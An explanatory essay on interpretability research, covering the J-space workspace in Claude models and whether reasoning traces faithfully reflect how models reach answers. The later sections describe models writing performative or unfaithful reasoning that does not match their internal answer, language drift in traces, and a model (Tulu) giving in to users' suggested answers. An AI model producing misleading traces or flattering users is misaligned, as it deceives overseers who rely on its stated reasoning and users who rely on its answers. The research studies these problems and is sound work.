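At each token, a language model holds a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. After the final layer, a fixed grid of weights, W_U, converts this list into a score for every possible next token. The model has no such conversion for the lists in its middle layers, but the Jacobian lens provides an approximate one.

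The researchers first work out how much each number in the final list, at the current token and at every later one, would change if a number in the list at layer ℓ changed slightly. These rates of change form a grid called a Jacobian. They then average the grids over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list at layer ℓ and token t, and the average covers every t and every t′ from t onwards. To read the list h that the model holds at some moment, they multiply it by this average and convert the result into scores:

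lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

"Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the model's current activity tends to make it output, now or later.

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effects of a single text. Suppose that shifting the network's activity slightly in one direction raises the score for "Paris" by 3 in one text but doesn't change it in nine others. The average effect is 0.3. If a shift in another direction raises the score for "Spanish" by 1 in all ten texts, the average effect is 1, so the lens associates that direction more strongly with "Spanish" than it associates the first with "Paris".

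Each token in the vocabulary thus gets its own direction, called a J-lens vector. Because there are more tokens than numbers in the list, combining enough of these vectors could reproduce almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activity that a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. The J-space component of a model's activity is the sum of this kind that best matches it, and it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows only the next token.

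To test whether a model uses a word in its J-space, the researchers swap it for another. If c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly "Spanish" and "French" are present, and v₁ and v₂ are their vectors, then

new h = h + (c₂ − c₁) × v₁ + (c₁ − c₂) × v₂

With c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 0.5, the swap subtracts 3.5 units of "Spanish", adds 3.5 units of "French", and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged.

### The same information used in two ways

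The central experiment used eight short passages that never named the language they were in. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that depend on the language and made the swap while the model processed the question. A second experiment used eleven passages with lines of fixed length. A model that continues such a text has to track how many characters are in a line to know where to break it. Here the swap replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

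| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |
| State the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
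| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks in about the right place | Breaks in the same place |

In the language experiment, when the model had to name or use the language, its answer followed the swap on nearly every trial. The swap hardly changed how the model continued the passage or detected the foreign sentence. The samples of eight and eleven passages are small, but effects this consistent don't need a large sample. The more serious limit is that the experiments cover only two kinds of information.

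The unchanged results mean slightly different things in the two experiments. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the language tasks, so the word was available when the model continued the passage, but the model did not depend on it. It could presumably rely on other activity, or on the Spanish words still in its context. In the line-length experiment, number words were almost entirely absent from the J-space when the model only had to continue the text. The swap had nothing to change, so its lack of effect adds little evidence beyond the absence of those words. When the question required the count, number words appeared, and the swap changed the answer.

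Another experiment suggests that a model can hold the same kind of information in two forms. The researchers told it to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, which made "Python" much stronger in the J-space. They also removed the J-space component from the model's activity and applied a probe, a small classifier that reads one property, to the rest. Imagining Python hardly changed the probe's reading, but real Python code clearly changed it. Results for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters were similar.

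### Unspoken steps in a single pass

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and recall that spiders have eight legs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6.

On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the answer directly took effect in later layers than swapping the middle step did, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first. This helps answer the objection that the vector for "spider" might already contain some "8".

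The J-space might still be only one of several places where the model keeps the middle step. Gurnee and colleagues therefore identified the activity for each middle step without the lens, by averaging over prompts that implied the step in different ways. They split this activity into its J-space component, typically 10 to 15 percent of the variation, and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

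| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The small component therefore accounted for most of the effect. The remainder had some effect, but mostly because later layers used it to restore the new concept to the J-space. The 39 percent of trials in which the J-space swap failed are harder to interpret, since the model may have used another route or the vectors may have matched its concepts poorly.

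The J-space holds only some of the steps, even in a short calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping 42 for 63 made 70 a likely answer (63 + 7), and swapping 21 for 63 pushed the model towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7), so the model applied the remaining steps correctly to the new number. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space. A general-purpose model can therefore carry out several steps in a single pass, like the tiny models He and colleagues trained.

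### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

The swaps change one word at a time. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to say next, because removing those could lower performance simply by deleting the answer. They applied this removal, called ablation, to fourteen tasks.

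Even when the ablation covered the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 kept roughly its normal scores on five of the fourteen tasks: answering multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying the sentiment of a text, and judging whether sentences were acceptable English. It fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on seven others: answering two-step questions, decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating, and writing sonnets. The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, once with a written reasoning trace and once without, and performance held up much better with the trace. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the model writes down intermediate results, it doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

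Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as deleting the J-space entirely and reports that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Both claims are stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers removed ten vectors per token in some of the layers, and the affected tasks do not all seem to require higher-order thinking. Performance fell on trivia questions, which often need only a single remembered fact, but was unaffected on multiple-choice exam questions.

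The form of the answer may explain part of this pattern. In all five tasks where performance held up after ablation, the model could choose from a few options or copy from a supplied text. In the seven where performance fell, it had to produce content it had not been given. Ablation might therefore impair the retrieval or composition of new content, whether or not the task needs deliberation. The mathematics results count somewhat against this explanation, because the model did better with a reasoning trace, which requires it to produce far more text.

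### Whether harder tasks simply break first

Removing part of a network might hurt performance on hard tasks before easy ones, even if the network processes both the same way. The researchers ran a control in which they removed random directions instead of J-lens vectors. This tests whether any removal of that kind would do similar damage, but it can't rule out that J-space ablation weakens the model in general, with performance dropping first on hard tasks.

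Researchers could check this with the state-trace method that Stephens and her co-authors applied to human reasoning, plotting each task's score under ablation against its score in smaller intact models. General weakness could explain the results if the tasks fell along a single rising curve, but not if ablation sharply lowered scores on some tasks that small models do well while largely preserving scores on harder ones. The written-trace result does not settle the question either, since a trace also makes each step easier.

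The swap experiments are better evidence against the objection. Naming a language is barely harder than noticing a foreign sentence in a passage, and Sonnet 4.5 did both correctly before the swap. Afterwards, it named Victor Hugo, which would have been a reasonable answer if the passage had been in French. One would expect a damaged model to make miscellaneous errors instead.

An experiment on avoiding a word gives further reason to doubt that difficulty explains everything. The researchers wrote 63 sentences that each implied something without naming it. One implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers left the first task largely intact but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided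 it. Removing another country had a much smaller effect. Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction.

The late-layer result is unsurprising, because those layers prepare the model's next word. The early-layer result is closer to what psychologists mean by overriding an intuition. The implied answer had to be in the model's J-space for the model to suppress it, but not for the model to output it automatically.

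### What "automatic" means here

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. It would then be trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The claim is empirical only if researchers can identify automatic tasks in some other way. They could do so for the Spanish passages, because language models are trained to continue text throughout the first stage of training, and the theory predicts that well-practised operations don't need the workspace. They had no such guide for most other tasks, and they acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

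Researchers could run an independent test by training a model to give immediate answers to two-step questions and repeating the swap at several points in training. If practice makes processing automatic, swapping the middle step should change the answer less and less often, even on questions the model could not have memorised. If the swap kept changing the answer however well the model performed, J-space independence would have little to do with automaticity as psychologists understand it.

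Automatic processing in this sense also differs from habit, which is insensitive to an outcome's value. The experiment does not show such insensitivity, because nobody made Spanish a worse choice before asking the model to continue. In the nearest test of value, the model chose between A and B. The prompt listed earlier choices, ending in A, and stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The J-space then contained words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reversed the next choice. The model was responding to the outcome, but the prompt described that outcome in words and included an instruction to consider switching.

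A model can use the J-space without deliberating. Naming Spanish depended on the J-space, although a person who recognises the language can name it without working through any steps. The results suggest a distinction between information the model can use for whatever a question requires and information it uses only for one practised operation. Deliberation presumably needs the first kind, but some quick answers need it too.

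### Concepts the lens can miss

The lens assigns one vector to each token, so it poorly represents concepts whose names take several tokens. "Photosynthesis", for example, shows up only as "phot". In one set of tests, the researchers made the same word swap in questions that asked for different facts about the word. Swapping one country for another changed the answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words at normal strength never worked. The model may do this arithmetic outside its workspace, or it may represent small numbers in a way that the J-lens vectors don't match.

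A task that seems automatic might therefore depend on workspace content that the lens misses. This explanation does not fit the Spanish passages well, because the lens detected the word there and the swap worked on other questions. It is more plausible for failures with numbers, though in the line-length test the lens found the count whenever the question required it.

The researchers also built a second kind of vector by averaging a model's activity just before it would say a particular word. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. These vectors worked about as well for long words as for short ones, which suggests that the J-space captures only part of a larger workspace. But this method sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps that lead to it.

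### A division of function within one network

The J-space consists of directions in the same lists of numbers that carry everything else, and the same layers process both. This counts against separate machinery, the strongest of the four senses of "separate systems". The evidence doesn't quite fit separate modes either, because the model does not switch between automatic and deliberate processing. In the sum above, both contributed to a single answer in one pass.

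Some parts of the network are nevertheless more specialised than others. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers switched off the 1 percent of heads that, judging by their weights, were best suited to passing on J-space content. In one test, they added a word to the model's J-space and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. It named the word in 54 percent of trials with these heads working and in 9 percent without them. In ordinary text, switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the same number of random heads.

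This is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be damage that spoils routine continuation but leaves flexible answers intact. Finding such damage would support the view that the two rely on separate machinery, and would count against Leibo and colleagues' theory.

### Commentaries and replications

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, they developed the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of this work. They think Claude meets one of their two criteria for machine consciousness, making selected information available for many uses, and shows preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. They also see the split between J-space tasks and automatic ones as the same division they found between conscious and unconscious processing in people. Their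 view carries weight because they know the human evidence well, though the result also favours their own theory.

They stress several differences between the J-space and the human workspace. The theory predicts that the brain has neurons specialised for the workspace, with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with the model's other processing. Brain activity also loops back and can continue without input. In a language model, each pass runs in one direction, though successive layers and tokens may partly make up for this.

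About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, while people can hold perhaps three or four items in working memory, but many of those vectors overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, the answer became prominent in the J-space in 95 percent of trials, but in only 72 percent when it also had to keep something like citrus fruits in mind. This drop resembles the effect of a memory load on people.

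Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment while the commentary was in progress. They blended the internal codes for two countries and placed the blend in an ordinary sentence. In the early layers, the model's activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other, and this shift was visible even without the lens. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points towards ignition, but they think it has not yet been fully demonstrated.

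Anthropic published the essay by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues with two other commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, wrote the other, which includes an independent replication of some of the paper's findings on a model with publicly available weights.

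Replication on open models matters because outsiders can't examine Claude's weights. Anthropic has released code for the lens and, with the website Neuronpedia, a demonstration that runs on open models. Getting sensible words from the lens in another model would show that the method works beyond Claude. To test the division between automatic and flexible processing, others would also need to repeat the swaps and ablations with more kinds of information than languages and line lengths. Researchers could also run the practice test on an open model by continuing to train it and checking whether a task gradually stops depending on the J-space.

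## Whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace

When researchers suppressed Claude's J-space, writing out its working helped it with mathematics problems. But a model can also complete several steps in a single forward pass, so it may have an answer before it writes any reasoning. If it then writes as though it were still working out that answer, the reasoning is performative. Researchers test for this by trying to read the answer partway through the trace, or by changing the trace to see whether the answer changes.

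### Reading the answer before the trace ends

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its trace. The first was an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the model's internal activity over all the tokens so far and turns it into probabilities for the options A to D. The second was forced answering, where the researchers cut the trace short and asked the model to choose an option at once, much as the two-response design does with people. In the third, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and either named the answer the trace had reached or replied that the trace had not reached one. The researchers scored each method on how often it matched the model's final answer, correct or not.

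They tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the beginning and improved together.

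Boppana and colleagues summarise this pattern as a performativity rate, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast the text reader's does, averaged over the trace. If both accuracies rise in a straight line, the rate is just the difference between the two total increases, as in these invented cases:

| Case | Probe, start → end | Text reader, start → end | Performativity rate |
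|---|---|---|---|
| Answer readable early, stated late | 85% → 95% | 25% → 95% | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Both improve together | 35% → 90% | 30% → 85% | 0.55 − 0.55 = 0 |
| Text always 30 points behind | 60% → 90% | 30% → 60% | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |

The real rates were much higher for the recall questions, whether the researchers used the probe or forced answers.

| Model | Probe, MMLU | Probe, GPQA | Forced answers, MMLU | Forced answers, GPQA |
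|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The agreement between the two methods matters because a probe might combine clues that the model had not yet combined, while forced answering requires the model itself to produce the answer.

In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90 percent before the trace began and stayed high, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. People may do something similar. In experiments by Bago and De Neys, most people who finished with the right answer had given it at the start.

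A high rate shows that an answer is already available but the text does not reveal it. It doesn't show that the model is pretending, because the text reader would also identify the answer later than the probe if the trace compared the options without naming a favourite. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the rate would be zero even if the text lagged behind the probe by the same amount throughout, as in the last invented case.

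Stopping the trace early is a more practical way to measure how much the remaining text adds. Boppana and colleagues report that it saves up to 80 percent of tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 differ somewhat. Stopping when the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80 percent confidence saved 50 percent on GPQA. In both cases R1 kept 97 percent of its original accuracy, so a score of 90 percent would drop to about 87. R1 could apparently have done without much of its text even on GPQA, where the rate was close to zero.

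### Backtracking and changes of answer

Boppana and colleagues counted backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's 522 MMLU traces. These occurred about 2 times per 100 steps in the 215 traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent, and 4.5 times in the others. If a model wrote "wait" or "actually" only because reasoning text usually contains such words, they should be just as common when it was confident from the start.

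According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifted a lot. A ratio of about two to one is much weaker. It suggests that many of these phrases reflect real uncertainty, but some appear in traces where the probe registers none.

The timing within a trace was less consistent. On MMLU, but not on GPQA, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after the probe's reading shifted as in stretches without a shift. In GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration seemed to come before the internal shift, as one would expect if writing the objection helped to change the answer. The patterns also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers counted as close together, so they do not establish which comes first.

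### Comparing every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined individual reasoning steps in nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step they estimated the probability of the correct answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to activity in its earlier layers. They counted the model as committed when this probability exceeded 0.3, and checked separately whether the answer had appeared in the text. Alignment is the share of steps at which these two measures agree. If the probability is above 0.3 from step 3 onward in a ten-step trace and the answer appears at step 8, the measures disagree at steps 3 to 7 and agree at the other five, so alignment is 50 percent.

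The average alignment was 61.9 percent. Li and colleagues attribute 58.0 percent of the mismatches they detected to text that continued after the internal answer had stabilised. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that some of the text made little difference.

The timing measure is less convincing. On one set of exam questions, alignment was 90 percent for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, 19 percent for the 14 billion model, and 90 percent again for the 32 billion model. Reasoning is unlikely to change that much and then change back as a model grows, so the measure may reflect something else, such as how each model words its answers. Li and colleagues also report that 85 percent of the supposedly superfluous steps occurred in cases where the model did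 not commit to its answer at least two steps before stating it. This fits poorly with their conclusion that models usually settle on an answer well before they state it.

In another of their tests, cutting a trace at one of these steps left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This result has a simpler explanation if these steps tend to come late, because cutting there would leave more of the useful reasoning in place.

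### Whether a readable answer is a settled one

A model can have an answer available before it writes any reasoning. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), a lens applied to a small Gemma model ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its trace. Activity at the question mark can't depend on later tokens, so the model must have computed "Canberra" from the question alone. It could still have changed its answer afterwards.

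*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can give the correct answer if asked at a given point in its trace, and whether the answer stays correct at every later point. Forcing an answer at a single point tests only the first. One of R1's traces in *Reasoning Theater* shows the difference. R1 was asked about printing part of a list in Python 3, and the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that fitted Python 2. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's reading changed.

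A forced answer also removes the chance to reconsider. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the probability of an answer after step k so as to include that chance:

p_k(a) = the sum, over every way the trace might continue after step k, of P(continuation) × P(answer a given that continuation)

Suppose a model forced to answer now would choose B with probability 0.9. If it can keep reasoning, it confirms B in 60 percent of continuations, and in the other 40 percent it finds a mistake and answers C. Then p_k(B) is 0.6, so the model is much less likely to end with B than the forced answer suggests. Estimating p_k(B) requires sampling many continuations from each point, which takes a lot of compute for long traces.

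Another problem with probes is that they may detect the option a model is about to name rather than its final answer, since the model's activity just before it writes a name must contain the information needed to produce that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes to predict the next option a model would mention and its final answer. They gave the model made-up logic puzzles with several candidate answers and applied the probes to its activity immediately before it named a wrong candidate. In one small Qwen model, the first probe identified the next name in 96.6 percent of cases, where chance was about 23 percent. At the same points, the final-answer probe was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6 percent.

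In the conclusions of these traces, the probe's accuracy at reading the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and 85.7 percent one token before. A high score that close to the answer shows that the model is about to write it. Treating every name the probe can read as a decision would imply that the model repeatedly changed its decision as it went through the candidates.

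This does not account for the results on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model on MMLU questions with thinking mode on, a probe could read the model's final answer more easily than the next option the trace mentioned. It could read the final answer well above the baseline even before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent, so the probe was not solving the questions itself. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiments, and Han and colleagues' attempt to vary them separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

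On the puzzles, Han and colleagues also replaced the model's internal activity before one candidate's name with the activity from before another's. The next name changed to match in 70 percent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without the replacement. They treat this as exploratory, and their other attempt to steer the final answer had no effect, so they could not establish when the model commits to an answer.

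### Cutting the trace and inserting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for later experiments by changing a model's trace to see whether its answer changed. To test the effect of a mistake, for example, they might change 120 to 100 in a trace that calculates 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120, then let the model continue. If the model answers 100, it has followed the trace. If it answers 120, the answer alone doesn't show whether it ignored the trace or read it and caught the error.

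They also cut traces short. *LIFT* (2025) turns this test into a measure of how much the answer depends on step i and everything after it:

dependence = log P(answer given the full trace) − log P(answer given only the steps before i)

If the probability is 0.90 with the full trace and 0.30 after the cut, the dependence is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probability only falls to 0.88, the dependence is about 0.02, and the removed part of the trace hardly affects this answer.

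Lanham and colleagues found that dependence on the trace varied widely between tasks, and that larger models depended on it less on most tasks. They also reworded the traces to test whether the phrasing carried hidden information that helped the models answer. Rewording didn't make the models perform worse, so their answers seemed to depend on the meaning of the traces rather than the exact wording. The models tested came before today's reward-trained reasoning models.

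*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about model size. It covers 25 models on a task that models need a trace to solve, and where the correct result of every step is known. Without a trace, even the capable models averaged 4.1 percent correct, no better than chance. When the researchers edited a step, larger models were more likely to give the answer that followed from the edit. Reliance on the trace correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99) with accuracy at individual steps.

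The two results are compatible if larger models can answer more questions without a trace but follow a trace more accurately when they need one. Reinforcement learning did not seem to explain the models' reliance on their steps, because base Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters relied on them about as much as versions with further training. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that base models already have many of the abilities that reasoning models use.

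*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) tested whether three small models used their reasoning traces on school mathematics problems. The researchers gave each model longer and longer parts of its own trace and measured the probability it assigned to its original answer. In nearly all the trained versions, this probability rose as the model received more of the trace. The exception was a version of Gemma trained on worked solutions, which the researchers had selected to match a reward-trained version with about 12 percent accuracy.

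Next, they gave the models traces of similar length from other questions. The probability of the original answer fell in every version they report, by an average of 0.92 in one Qwen run but only 0.05 in one Gemma run. So the models were using the trace's content and not just the extra tokens. However, a trace for a school mathematics problem usually ends with the result, and a model that copied the last number would show the same drop. Swapping only the lines before the last one would help separate copying from reasoning.

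### Resampling single sentences

Cutting a trace removes everything after a certain point, so it can't show which sentence mattered. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that most influenced the final answer. Studies of this kind often use resampling, in which researchers have the model continue many times from the same point and compare the answers it reaches. Suppose 40 out of 100 continuations reach answer B when they start just before a sentence, and 85 out of 100 when they start just after it. The sentence has raised the chance of B by 45 percentage points, even if the trace doesn't mention B until much later.

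*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) deletes a sentence from the reasoning trace, keeps the rest, and measures how much the model's predictions change in the sentences that follow. But if a later sentence repeats what the deleted one established, the model can recover it from there. The deleted sentence would then appear to make no difference, even though the model might not have written the later one without it.

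*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracks how the probability of reaching a particular answer changes over the course of a reasoning trace on mathematics problems. Wrong final answers were rarely fixed from the start, and a thinking model was more likely to drift towards one gradually than to jump to it. The text in these traces affects the answer, though not usefully. This still counts as deliberation, because deliberation need not improve the answer.

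### Filler tokens

A reasoning trace gives the model extra forward passes as well as words, and the passes alone might improve its answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the trace with a row of dots. The dots did not improve performance as the real trace had, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

Later work found that models can learn to use such filler tokens if they are trained with them. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added spaces, full stops, dashes and other fillers without any special training. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights, but by much less in larger models, and too many fillers seriously hurt performance. They tried six kinds of filler in numbers from 16 to 8,192, so the largest gain partly reflects picking the best of many combinations.

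Filler also can't replace a trace on problems like the cups, which need a long series of steps. It gives the model more room for parallel calculations, but the dots are the same whatever the model has calculated, so later passes have no written result to start from.

### The objection to calling traces thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, is a prominent critic of describing traces as thinking. Neither learning to write like people nor being rewarded for correct answers guarantees that the steps in a model's trace mean what they seem to mean, or that they produce the answer that follows. Boppana and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Palod, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati that found only a brittle correlation between the length of a trace and the difficulty of the problem.

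*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes the objection more concrete with experiments on corrupted training data. Researchers trained models on artificial school mathematics problems whose traces a program could check. For some models, they swapped the traces between unrelated problems. These models still correctly answered 82 percent of problems that resembled those in training, although they never wrote a valid trace. Shuffling a tenth of the tokens in part of each training trace also hardly reduced accuracy, even on less familiar problems, and the models trained on these traces never wrote a valid one either.

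A correct answer after a trace is therefore weak evidence that the trace contains a correct argument. But the models in that experiment had learned from traces that were useless for the problem, so training favored finding the answer some other way. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write irrelevant text and still answer correctly, but not whether the answers of a model trained on sound traces depend on the traces it writes. The researchers acknowledge that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

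The best reply to Kambhampati is to alter a trained model's trace and see how this affects its answers. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, capable models failed the task when they had no trace, and when a step was edited, their answers tended to change too. On that task, the steps were part of how the models reached the answer. This is enough to call the process deliberation, without assuming that the models think as people do.

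The reply does not apply to every trace, and the words in a trace can affect the answer without meaning what a reader takes them to mean. Sullivan and Koller argue that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on how far a model's language can drift from ordinary usage. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that some reasoning models write passages that look like nonsense and that removing these passages considerably lowers performance. Calling such passages thinking would correctly imply that they have a use, but would not explain what the model uses them for.

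### What difficulty explains

Many of the disagreements shrink once we ask whether the model could have answered without a trace. R1 could often answer recall questions at once, so its trace lagged behind the answer it had already reached, whereas on GPQA it reached the answer as it wrote. The final answer was also readable earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones on the same MMLU questions. A small model can therefore need to work through a question for which a large model's trace is mostly performative.

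The reasoning trace matters more when a model can work out the answer in writing, which isn't possible for every hard question. A model that doesn't know an obscure date, for example, can't derive it by writing more. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows this difference in Tulu, an open model that tends to give in when the user suggests an answer. After reward training, Tulu gave in on 90 percent of arithmetic questions when it answered directly and on 1 percent when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning reduced the figure only from 96 to 65 percent. A model can work out an arithmetic answer independently of the user's suggestion, but thinking longer about a fact gives it much less basis for rejecting the suggestion.

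Some evidence still doesn't fit the view that a trace is performative only when the model could do without it. GPT-OSS had a performativity rate of 0.227 on GPQA, about half its rate on MMLU but far above R1's, although the questions were hard for both models. Li and colleagues found that the internal answer and the text tended to be less aligned where writing a trace improved accuracy more (r = −0.42). On that view, alignment should be higher there. However, much of this correlation came from a single set of planning problems, and the doubts about their timing measure apply here too.

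Those planning problems suggest that a trace could be useful only at first. A model might need its first few written steps to find a route, then write out the rest even though it already has the answer. The later steps would be performative, and a single score for the whole trace would hide the change. Researchers could test this with the cups task by reading the answer and editing the trace at every step. If the model works this way, edits should stop changing the answer at about the point where it becomes readable and stays the same. If edits still changed the answer well after that point, the answer would have been readable before the model had settled on it.

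## Whether stated reasons match actual causes, in people and models

A reasoning trace can contribute to an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. A faithful trace reports the factors that determined the answer, so researchers need to know what those factors were to test faithfulness. Psychologists had the same problem with people's explanations of their choices, and they solved it by influencing the choices and then asking people why they had chosen as they did.

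### Reasons given afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

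In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

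Some of these students may have given the right reason. If 10 percent would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it after learning the pair didn't need the prompt. The researchers knew only the difference between groups, so they couldn't tell which students had given a false reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

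A third experiment gives better evidence about where such explanations come from. Students read a distressing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving they found the scene, yet 86 percent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying a general theory of what makes a scene moving. On this account, people can explain their behaviour correctly when the cause is obvious, but only because their theory happens to fit.

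*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stockings study mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know that she was comparing how the stockings felt without knowing that their position had influenced the comparison. Her report would be incomplete, but it would correctly describe something she did.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify false reasons in individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent even including those they said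 later that they had noticed.

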